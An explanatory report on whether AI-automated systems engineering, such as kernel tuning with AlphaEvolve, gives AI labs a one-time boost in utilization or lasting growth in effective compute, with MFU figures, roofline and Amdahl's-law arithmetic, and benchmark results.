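# Does automating AI systems engineering give a one-time efficiency gain or sustained growth in effective compute?

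## Effective compute and the difference between a level gain and a growth gain

Systems engineering, in an AI laboratory, is the work of making a given AI computation run fast and correctly on given hardware. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share. One of them is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Researchers disagree about how this automation affects the pace of AI progress. Some think it gives a one-time gain by getting more work out of the same chips until little idle capacity remains. Others think it adds to the yearly rate of progress for as long as it continues.

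### What systems engineers do

AI labs train their models on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. An accelerator is fast only while software keeps it busy. Much of that software consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. When the matrices are large, the chip's main memory can't deliver numbers nearly as fast as the arithmetic units can multiply them. So the kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, copies a few tiles into a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and uses each number many times before fetching more. If the tiles are too small, the units sit idle waiting for data, and if they are too large, they don't fit in the fast memory. The best size differs from chip to chip, which is one reason a kernel tuned for one generation can be slow on the next.

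*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) grades AI-written kernels using the roofline model, a standard bound on kernel speed. The bound is the smaller of two numbers. The first is the chip's peak throughput, the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format. The second is the memory's bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the kernel performs on each byte it fetches. If a chip peaks at 1,000 trillion operations per second and its memory delivers 4 trillion bytes per second, a kernel must perform at least 250 operations per byte to reach the peak. Below that ratio, the only way to raise the bound is to fetch less data for the same work.

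Distributed training spreads one training run over many accelerators, often thousands. In a common arrangement, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different batches of text. After every step, the groups must average their gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters) before any of them can continue. If they start averaging only after computing all the gradients, the whole cluster sits idle while data crosses the network. An engineer can shorten the wait by having the chips send the gradients for the model's last layers, which are ready first, while they compute the rest.

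Engineers also debug training runs. Three weeks into a run, the model's error may suddenly climb because of a corrupt batch of data, a rounding fault in a new kernel, or a chip that returns wrong sums without warning. The engineer replays the same step on other machines, swapping one component at a time, until the fault disappears. AI systems have not mastered this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. AI systems are better suited to writing kernels, because experts follow a simple loop. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes it as writing a candidate, timing it, keeping it if it is faster, discarding it if it is slower, and starting again.

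### Effective compute as a product

Researchers usually compare improvements such as a faster kernel and a purchase of more chips by their effect on effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early attempt to split the growth of effective compute into better chips, more spending on chips, and better algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, defines effective compute for training as the gain in efficiency times the training compute, which is the number of operations used to train a model. If new methods reach an old result with a third of the operations, a laboratory has three times the effective compute on the same hardware.

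Training compute itself has several parts, so the full product is

E = N × P × U × T × A

N is the number of chips, and P is the peak throughput of each. U is utilization, the share of that peak used for operations the model mathematically requires. T is running time, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed reference year. Training compute is the product of N, P, U and T. For example, ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% utilization, perform about 3 × 10^25 useful operations.

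Most systems engineering affects U, and some affects T, since a run that crashes less often loses fewer hours. A faster kernel does not change A, because the model still needs the same number of operations but completes them sooner.

A is the hardest factor to measure. Tom Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), guesses at how AI companies measure it, using invented numbers. In his example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations. It then uses the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to estimate that they would have needed 10^26 operations to do as well. The year's gain is the ratio of the two, a little over three. Published estimates of the real figure vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given result halves roughly every eight months, which is a gain of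 about 2.8× a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of about 10× a year, including gains from better training data, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

The product is also a simplification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but lists what the single number leaves out. For example, some calculations have to happen one after another, and extra chips do not speed those up. The factors are also not fully independent. Davidson gives an example, again invented, of a model design that saves a factor of 1.1 in small training runs and a factor of 4 in very large ones. With such a design, anything that raises training compute, including a utilization gain, also raises A somewhat.

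With those reservations, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln E = ln N + ln P + ln U + ln T + ln A

The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If a laboratory doubles its chips in a year, buys chips with a 25% higher peak and doubles its algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 2 = 5. In natural logarithms, the sum is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.69 ≈ 1.61. Utilization adds nothing to growth in this example, however high it is, because it did not change.

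### A doubling against a faster rate

A level gain multiplies effective compute once, with lasting effect, but leaves its later growth rate unchanged. A growth gain lastingly increases the growth rate. Suppose effective compute grows fivefold a year at two laboratories, and one of them also gets a level gain, a single doubling from better kernels on the first day. A third laboratory gets no doubling, but its effective compute grows sixfold a year, which is a growth gain relative to the other two.

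| Effective compute | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| Fivefold a year, one doubling | 2 | 10 | 50 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Sixfold a year | 1 | 6 | 36 | 216 | 1,296 |

The second laboratory, which had the doubling, always stays about 5.2 months ahead of the first, because the first needs ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years to reach the second's current level. The gap between them in operations widens every year, which can look like compounding even though the lead in time is constant. The third laboratory's lead over the first grows by about 1.4 months each year, and it overtakes the second shortly before the end of year four.

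### Why a ceiling on utilization leaves the question open

Utilization cannot exceed 100%, and in practice it stays well below that. A laboratory that starts at 40% can therefore gain at most a factor of 2.5 from improving it. That gain averages 9.6% a year if spread over ten years, but only 0.9% a year over a hundred. Any factor with a finite total gain can add to growth for a while, but its average contribution approaches zero over time. Running time has a similar limit, because no chip can work more than 8,760 hours in a normal year. The maximum gain from utilization depends on the starting point, which is uncertain. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) puts utilization at about 20% for recent training runs such as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, while Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculates about 37% for the same model. The maximum remaining gain would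 be a factor of 5 under the first estimate and 2.7 under the second.

Systems engineering can give more than a level gain, because engineers measure utilization against peak throughput, which rises with new hardware. Suppose a laboratory running at 40% utilization replaces its chips with new ones that have twice the peak throughput, but its old kernels run no faster on them. Utilization falls to 20%. The engineers then spend months rewriting kernels to bring it back to 40%, which doubles the laboratory's real speed. U is unchanged over the whole period, so the sum of logarithms assigns the entire doubling to P, even though it would not have happened without the engineers. The numerator of utilization can change too, since a new model design changes which operations the model requires. Fast, inexpensive kernels can also make practical a design that researchers would otherwise have dropped,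 and that gain is counted in A, which has no ceiling at 1.

The fact that engineering work recurs with each generation of chips does not by itself mean that automating it produces a growth gain. If people would have brought the new chips back to 40% within a year, and AI does it in a month, the laboratory is ahead for eleven months and then back where it would have been without automation. The next generation of chips brings another eleven-month lead, which does not add to the first. Automation produces a growth gain only if it adds an improvement with each generation that people would not have reached, and those improvements multiply.

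### Amdahl's law

There is a second limit, this time on what a single improvement can do. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, states that speeding up one part of a task helps only in proportion to that part's share of the time. If a part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes faster by the factor

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

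According to *AutoKernel*, matrix multiplications typically take 60 to 80% of a large language model's GPU time. At a 70% share, doubling their speed makes the whole model 1 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 1.54 times faster. For a kernel with a 5% share, *AutoKernel* gives a gain of only 1.03×, which matches the formula's result for a doubling, and even an infinitely fast kernel would bring no more than 1.05×. Each further doubling of matrix multiplication speed also gains less, because these operations take up a smaller share of the remaining time. After the first doubling their share is 54%, so a second doubling gives 1.37× and a third 1.23×.

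The same arithmetic applies to engineering work. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports the timing of one run in which an AI agent made 40 attempts to optimize a single kernel. The language model accounted for about 21% of the time, and compiling, running and profiling the code took the other 79%. If the language model had answered instantly, the run would have been faster by a factor of 1.27.

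### The two positions

The gain is one-time only if utilization has a ceiling and the other factors stop creating new room for improvement beneath it. Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that store models in fewer bits, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that they are about to stop. In his account, performance per cost peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that a chip designer can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, special circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The limit is physical. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper, but data movement does not keep pace, so a manufacturer can always advertise a higher peak speed than the memory can support. Dettmers expects improvements to racks and data centers to run out too, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

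That leaves algorithmic efficiency, where the argument is about diminishing returns. New ideas in a crowded field mostly refine old ones, so in Dettmers's view steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the objection that progress also requires experiments that use a lot of compute, so a laboratory with unlimited AI programmers would still be waiting for chips. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a version of Amdahl's problem. Its model defines effective compute as the capacity to run AI researchers and holds the number of physical chips fixed. Under those assumptions, efficiency gains alone eventually stall on the research tasks that AI cannot yet do. Together, these arguments imply that automation brings utilization to its practical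 ceiling some months sooner than people would have, after which growth returns to its old rate or falls below it.

The opposing case starts from how much computing capacity is wasted. Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at the cloud company Together AI, responded to the talk of a hardware wall a week after Dettmers's essay. Together AI summarizes his argument as follows: there is a lot of capacity to recover, since training runs at 20% utilization and inference (running finished models) often in single digits, and the models of late 2025 came from older hardware anyway. Recovering that capacity once would be a large level gain. Sustained growth would require the waste to recur, and there is some reason to think it does. Without AI help, many developers may not finish tuning their software for one GPU generation before the next arrives, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization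 Agents*. If so, some of each generation's potential performance is never used, and automated engineers could recover it every time. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) also connects kernels to algorithms, because fast kernels make newer designs workable, such as models that activate only some of their parts for each word.

The boldest part of the case is a feedback loop described by Chan and colleagues, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems. They grant that diminishing returns, scarce compute and data, tasks that resist automation and long training runs all work against it. Once AI does all the research, whether the loop outpaces diminishing returns depends on r, the returns to research effort. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress slows over time if r is below 1, holds its pace if r is exactly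 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with wide uncertainty. On this view, a kernel that halves the cost of a training run matters mainly because the freed chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers.

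## How much unused capacity a training run leaves

A laboratory's maximum gain from better utilization is the highest utilization that real hardware can reach divided by the utilization of its current training runs. Engineers measure both as model FLOP utilization (MFU), where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as multiplication or addition.

### Calculating utilization

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. Every matrix multiplication in the forward direction becomes two in the backward direction, one for the gradients of the parameters and one for the error signal that the preceding layer needs. That adds 4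 operations per parameter, for a total of 6. If a model with N parameters trains on R tokens per second, then

MFU = 6 × N × R / peak throughput of all the chips

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Training takes 6 × 405 billion, or 2.43 trillion, operations per token. Each GPU performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second (400 teraFLOP/s), which is about 40% of the H100's peak of 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Meta reports 41% utilization, presumably because 400 is a rounded figure. The whole run used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take 16,384 GPUs about 67 days at that speed and 27 days at peak speed.

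The rule of 6 leaves out attention, which relates each token to the tokens before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for attention equal to 12 × the number of layers × the width of the model × the length of the text. For Llama 3 405B and texts of 8,192 tokens, this adds 0.2 trillion operations per token, or 8%. Only some laboratories include attention, so small differences between published figures mean little. Number format matters more, because a chip's peak speed is higher when numbers have fewer bits.

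*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) reports that the utilization shown by ordinary GPU monitoring can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for data from memory still registers as busy.

### The published record

*MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a tool for simulating AI infrastructure, cites figures from Google's PaLM (2022), an early reference point. ByteDance published its own figures in *MegaScale* (2024), which describes software for training on more than 10,000 GPUs. Both cases, like Llama 3, involve dense models, in which every token uses every parameter.

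Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a token passes through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula counts only the parameters that a token uses. Nvidia benchmarked two models of this kind in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Reflection AI documented a full training run in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

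| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Chips | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion (all) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | *MLSYSIM* |
| ByteDance benchmark | 175 billion (all) | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | 55% | *MegaScale* |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion (all) | 16,384 H100 | 41% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Qwen3-235B benchmark | 235 billion (22 billion) | 256 H100 | 32% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
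| Beam | 501 billion (23 billion) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The Qwen3 figure is Nvidia's measured 320 teraFLOP/s divided by the peak of 989. It is somewhat high because Nvidia forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which real training does not guarantee. Beam's 21% applies to steady running. Including the slow steps after each restart lowers the average to 18%, and interruptions of all kinds took another 23% of the calendar time.

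Other recent runs fall in the same range. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that ByteDance reached between 28% and 32% with a 352-billion-parameter mixture of experts. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an average of 21% for a run on up to 512 GPUs, with 31% in its best stretches. Small dense models still do much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for one on H100s.

The share of peak capacity left unused in the largest documented training runs has grown from roughly half to roughly four fifths, because peak throughput rose faster than engineers, working with harder models, could make use of it. Each chip still delivers more than before. A GB300 at 21% of its peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s delivers about 473 teraFLOP/s, while Meta's H100s delivered 400.

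### Memory traffic and the roofline

Some of the loss occurs inside a single chip, when a kernel has to wait for memory. An H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so by the roofline model a kernel must perform about 295 operations on each byte (989 / 3.35) to reach the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations per second.

Large matrix multiplications meet this requirement. Multiplying two square BF16 matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, because the two inputs and the result each contain n² two-byte numbers. The ratio is n/3 operations per byte, so n must be at least about 885. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives nearly the same size, 896, for 8-bit numbers. The matrices in Llama 3 405B have 16,384 or more rows, which is enough even when eight GPUs split each matrix.

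By contrast, a chip adding two lists of numbers performs only one operation for every 6 bytes it moves, so an H100 cannot exceed 0.06% of its peak. Models contain many similar steps that involve little arithmetic, such as rescaling a layer's outputs. Software can recover most of the time they take through fusion, in which one kernel does several steps while the numbers are still in fast memory.

Generating text for one user is an extreme case, because the chip must read every parameter from memory for each token. A BF16 parameter occupies 2 bytes and takes part in 2 operations per token, so the chip performs 1 operation per byte it reads. Full speed requires 295, so the chip can reach at most 0.34% of its peak. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read them, so it cannot generate more than about 210 tokens per second.

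The usual remedy is a larger batch, which NVIDIA recommends for raising the number of operations per byte. If the chip serves 32 users at once, it reads each parameter once and uses it 32 times, and the limit rises to 32/295, or 11% of peak. If the parameters were the only data, about 295 users would allow full speed. But each conversation also has a cache of earlier results, as imec's *What is your GPU* explains, and the chip must read it for every new token. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up about 1.07 gigabytes. With 32 such conversations, the caches together are twice the size of the parameters, and the chip reaches only about 4% of its peak.

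Ordinary training avoids this problem because it processes so many tokens together. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of its run. Reinforcement learning still has the problem because the model has to generate the text it learns from.

### Losses between chips

Chips also lose time waiting for each other. In a mixture of experts, tokens must travel to the GPUs that hold their experts and then back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that this traffic can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time if engineers do nothing about it. The main remedy is to overlap the traffic with arithmetic, as engineers also do with gradients. *AsyncHZP* (2025) reports that scheduling this overlap better raised utilization for a 100-billion-parameter mixture of experts from 24.6% to 27.1%.

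ByteDance's engineers raised the MFU of a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs from 47.7% to 65.3% and measured how much each change contributed. Systems engineering in the strict sense accounted for about half of the gain of 17.6 percentage points. Overlapping communication with arithmetic added 6.2 points, faster kernels 1.7 and assorted fixes 1.1. The other 8.6 points came from changes to the model's design and from a different optimizer that allowed larger batches.

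Overlap between computation and communication can fail in ways that are hard to see. While training Beam, Reflection AI's engineers found that a kernel for normalization, an operation that takes little compute, occupied so many of the GPU's processors that it held up communication. Replacing it with a faster kernel that left room for the network traffic shortened each training step by 10%, more than the time spent in the normalization kernel alone would suggest.

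MFU also depends on how engineers divide the model among chips. In *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs reached between 47% and 62% MFU depending on the layout, and some layouts ran out of memory. Automated search suits this problem, but it may find little to improve at a laboratory with good engineers. Given the details of Llama 3 405B and Meta's cluster, the optimizer in *MLSYSIM* chose the same 8-way split of each matrix and 16-way split of the layers that Meta had used.

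Splitting the layers causes a loss of its own. The chips form a pipeline, in which each stage holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The later stages have nothing to do while the pipeline fills, and the early ones have nothing to do while it empties. To limit the waiting, engineers cut each batch into m microbatches that follow one another through the P stages. The idle share is

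(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the idle share is 48%. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, proposed giving each stage several separate slices of the model, so that every microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. With eight passes, m in the formula becomes 8m and the idle share falls to 10%. A later schedule removes the idle time completely by postponing the calculation of the parameters' gradients, which no other stage needs, until a stage would otherwise be idle. This schedule needs about twice the memory and at least 2P − 1 microbatches.

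Memory shortages cause another loss, recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and if they don't fit in memory, the chips discard them and calculate them again. A training step then takes as much computation as four forward passes instead of three. MFU does not count the repeated work, so it cannot exceed 75% under full recomputation. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports an MFU of 26% for an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 GB200 GPUs, or 33% with the repeated work included. Narayanan and colleagues reported 52% of peak for a trillion-parameter model in 2021, but that figure includes recomputation, and the MFU was probably nearer 39%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) calls recomputation "an immense tax" on DeepMind's model Gopher. Engineers can often avoid recomputation by managing memory better in software, and both Meta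 and Reflection AI did without it in the main part of pretraining.

Smaller losses come from chips sitting idle while they wait for other machines or for the CPU. ByteDance's engineers found that MFU slowly declined during a long run, partly because Python's garbage collection (the automatic clearing of unused memory) paused machines at different moments and made the others wait. Reflection AI now runs garbage collection on every machine at the same time, every 50 steps. Nvidia found that on its newest systems the CPU often cannot start kernels fast enough to keep the GPU busy, so its engineers recorded sequences of kernels in advance and replayed them.

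Software has little control over heat and power limits. A GPU lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or draws too much power, and Meta saw throughput vary by 1 to 2% over the day as the temperature changed.

### A practical ceiling

Even a perfect training program could not reach 100% of a chip's advertised peak speed, because a single large matrix multiplication doesn't. According to an engineering handbook that *Deep Ignorance* cites, the best measured speed on an H100 is 794.5 teraFLOP/s, which is 80% of the advertised peak. *LLMQ* (2025) reports about 75% for Nvidia's L40S and 70% for the small DGX Spark. Two consumer cards slightly exceeded their official peaks, though, which is possible because the peak is a manufacturer's specification and not a physical limit.

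If the ceiling is 80%, a run at 40% MFU on H100s could become twice as fast, but only if the chips multiplied large matrices without a pause. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time in Llama 3 405B and less than half in DeepSeek-V3. Ignoring attention, multiplications at 80% of peak would give an MFU of 56% if they took 70% of the time, and 40% if they took half. Engineers would therefore also have to shorten the remaining work or overlap it with the multiplications. ByteDance reached 65% on 256 GPUs with a dense model, which it had modified, and this shows how far a team can get with a dense model. If 65% is the realistic limit, the run at 40% can become about 1.6 times as fast.

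A run like Beam's seems to have more room to improve, by up to a factor of 3.1 if the limit is 65% or 3.8 if it is 80%. These numbers assume that a mixture of experts can match a dense model, and none of the runs above comes close. Nvidia's benchmarks offer a safer comparison. Qwen3-235B uses about as many parameters per token as Beam, and in BF16 it processed 5,100 tokens per second on each GB200, a slightly older chip than Beam's. By the rule of 6, that is 673 teraFLOP/s, or 1.4 times Beam's speed. The benchmark used 256 chips and an artificially even load, but it shows that existing software can recover at least part of the gap.

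### Whether utilization falls as clusters grow

The ceiling could also fall as training runs get larger. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept the total batch size the same, MFU fell from 43% to 41%, because each group of chips had fewer sequences to work on. ByteDance compared two sets of training software at 3,072 and 12,288 GPUs. At the larger size, MFU fell from 48.7% to 41.2% with the older Megatron-LM, a 15% loss of speed per chip, and from 59.1% to 55.2% with MegaScale, a 7% loss. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel kept about 90% efficiency while expanding a run from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, 2026). Good software therefore prevents much of the decline in clusters of this size.

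Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this cannot continue indefinitely, because spreading a matrix multiplication over more chips gives each chip smaller matrices. Halving all three dimensions of a multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that a well-written kernel can hide memory traffic behind arithmetic while the matrices are large. Below some size, there is too little arithmetic to hide it.

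Larger batches would keep the matrices large, but beyond the critical batch size, adding text to a batch hardly improves each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this limit grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with a million times more compute can use a batch only ten times larger. The rest of the extra work has to be done in additional steps, one after another.

In simulations of three-month training runs under these assumptions, utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when dense models on H100s are trained with more than about 2 × 10^28 operations. For sparse models, this happens above 7 × 10^28. Above roughly 2 × 10^31 operations, a run cannot finish in three months with any number of chips, because the layers and steps must run in sequence and each matrix multiplication takes at least about 9 microseconds, including communication.

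These thresholds are far above the documented runs. Llama 3 405B used about 500 times less compute than the first threshold, 2 × 10^28 operations, which would require some six million H100s at the speed Meta achieved. Beam used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the rule of 6, which is 6,000 times less than that threshold, so its low utilization must have other causes. Developers may also run out of money before they reach the physical limits, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

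Better software would not move the thresholds much, because the simulation already assumes very good software. It searches for the fastest way to divide the work, overlaps communication with arithmetic, and ignores failures and recomputation. Automated engineers could bring a real cluster closer to the simulated curve, but they could not raise the curve by the same methods. The 9 microseconds of delay include a software component of about 4.5 microseconds, the minimum that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured for standard multiplication kernels on an A100. The maximum size of a run grows with the inverse square of the delay, so even if perfect kernels eliminated that half, the final limit would rise only fourfold.

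Hardware changes could have a larger effect. In the simulation, connecting the entire cluster at the speed now used between GPUs within a server raises the threshold for dense models from 2 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 operations. Also cutting all delays tenfold raises it to 5 × 10^31, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

The scale at which utilization starts to decline depends most on the critical batch size. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the critical batch size grows roughly as the cube root of training compute. If they are right, the decline would not begin until about 3 × 10^33 operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, and they complained in 2024 that hardly anyone had studied how the critical batch size scales. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), at the chip company Cerebras, have since done so. A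 training method that tolerates larger batches would keep utilization up on very large clusters, but it would come from machine-learning research rather than kernel tuning.

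## What automated systems engineering has achieved so far

Large training runs could become roughly 1.6 to 4 times as fast on the chips they already use. Google has reported that AI achieved some of this speedup in practice, including a cut of about 1% in the time it takes to train Gemini, its main family of models. On benchmarks, AI systems have sped up code by factors of 2, 50 and even 400. These speedups vary mostly because the quality of the starting code varied.

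### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

Google's results come from AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). Engineers first give it a working program, however crude, and mark the parts it may change. They also write an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve tries to make these scores as high as possible, so the score for a kernel can be its running time with a minus sign.

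The loop then runs by itself. Software draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background material the engineers supplied. A language model replies with edits, each quoting a passage of code and giving its replacement. The software applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program. The program and its scores then enter the database, and a later round may build on it.

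In the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve, Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly supplied many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The evaluator ran each program on small tests first, so broken programs used little compute. A promising program could take around 100 hours of computing to evaluate. Evaluations this large were practical because AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of attempts, while its predecessor FunSearch had needed millions.

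A search that always built on the best program so far could get stuck on minor variations of one idea. AlphaEvolve's database therefore borrows from two older methods, one that keeps the best program of each of many kinds and one that lets separate populations evolve side by side. When the researchers removed evolution and gave the language model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both mathematical problems used for the comparison. They did not run this comparison on kernels.

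AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions a computer can grade. Timing a kernel takes seconds, so kernels suit it well. It would be far harder to use for a change that might destabilize a three-month training run, because testing for instability would require something close to the full run.

### What Google gained

The result most relevant to training involves a matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini. The kernel needs a rule for choosing tile sizes, because the best sizes depend on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. Engineers used to either run an automatic search, repeating it whenever a shape changed, or spend months writing a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve rewrote such a rule. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, let AlphaEvolve optimize for half of the shapes and tested the result on the other half, so memorizing particular shapes would not have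 helped. Changing the rule could not make the kernel's answers wrong, because the rule only determines how the kernel divides up the multiplication.

The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and Google put the rule into production. The work took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering.

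AlphaEvolve also rewrote a rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half of its processors are idle. For each available machine, the new rule calculates the share c of the free processor capacity that the job would take, and the share m of the free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job generally goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to the least when c and m are equal, so the rule favors machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. A machine where the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4. One where it would take 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75.

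After introducing this rule across its data centers, Google measured an average gain of 0.7% of its total computing resources over the old rule, roughly equivalent to owning 0.7% more machines. But the formula considers only processors and memory, and Novikov and colleagues do not say how much of the recovered capacity is on accelerators.

In a third project, AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32%, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs by 15%. It directly edited code that Google's compiler had already heavily optimized, which is hard for people to do because the code is in a format meant for debugging. AlphaEvolve compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The kernel is used for inference on GPUs, so the speedup doesn't reduce training time.

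AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. Google's ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

Making the kernel 23% faster cut total training time by only 1% because, as Amdahl's law describes, the saving was limited by the kernel's small share of that time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If this reduced the total by 1%, the kernel must have taken up 0.01 / 0.187 = 5.3% of training time. Since the 1% is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 2.7% to 8%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only around 5% of training time.

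Matrix multiplications usually take most of the GPU time, so this kernel must do only a small part of them. If AlphaEvolve could speed up all of them by 23%, and they took 70% of the time, training time would fall by 13%. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because Google's engineers had good reason to start with a kernel they expected to improve.

The saving in engineering time may be worth more than the 1%. When tuning a kernel takes days, engineers can also tune kernels that weren't worth several months of work. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and expect improvements to take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

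### Results since 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, it had also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes for each request by 20%. Google DeepMind gave no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

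Some AlphaEvolve customers have had much larger gains than Google. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up both training and running models of the forces between atoms by about 4×. Google DeepMind does not describe the code these companies started with, and it has a commercial interest in the results because Google sells access to AlphaEvolve. Still, a payments company could plausibly have started with less efficient training code than Google's.

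### KernelBench and METR's larger budget

Google's figures cover only the projects it chose to publish. Benchmarks give a better idea of how often AI succeeds, because researchers fix the tasks in advance. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) has 250 tasks, each a piece of AI code written in the programming library PyTorch. 100 tasks contain a single operation, 100 a short sequence of operations that a kernel could fuse, and 50 a complete model, such as the image classifier AlexNet. The AI has to return a faster version that produces the same output. An automatic checker compares the outputs of the two versions on five random inputs and times both versions.

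The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues focused on fast_1, which counts every correct speedup. Their main baseline was PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which runs one prewritten kernel after another. They also compared against torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations where it can.

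With one attempt per task, no language model beat eager mode on more than 12% of the single operations or of the complete models. DeepSeek R1 did best on the sequences, beating eager mode on 36% of them. Many kernels crashed or gave wrong answers. Models that reason before answering got somewhat fewer than 55% of kernels wrong, while the others got more than 70% wrong.

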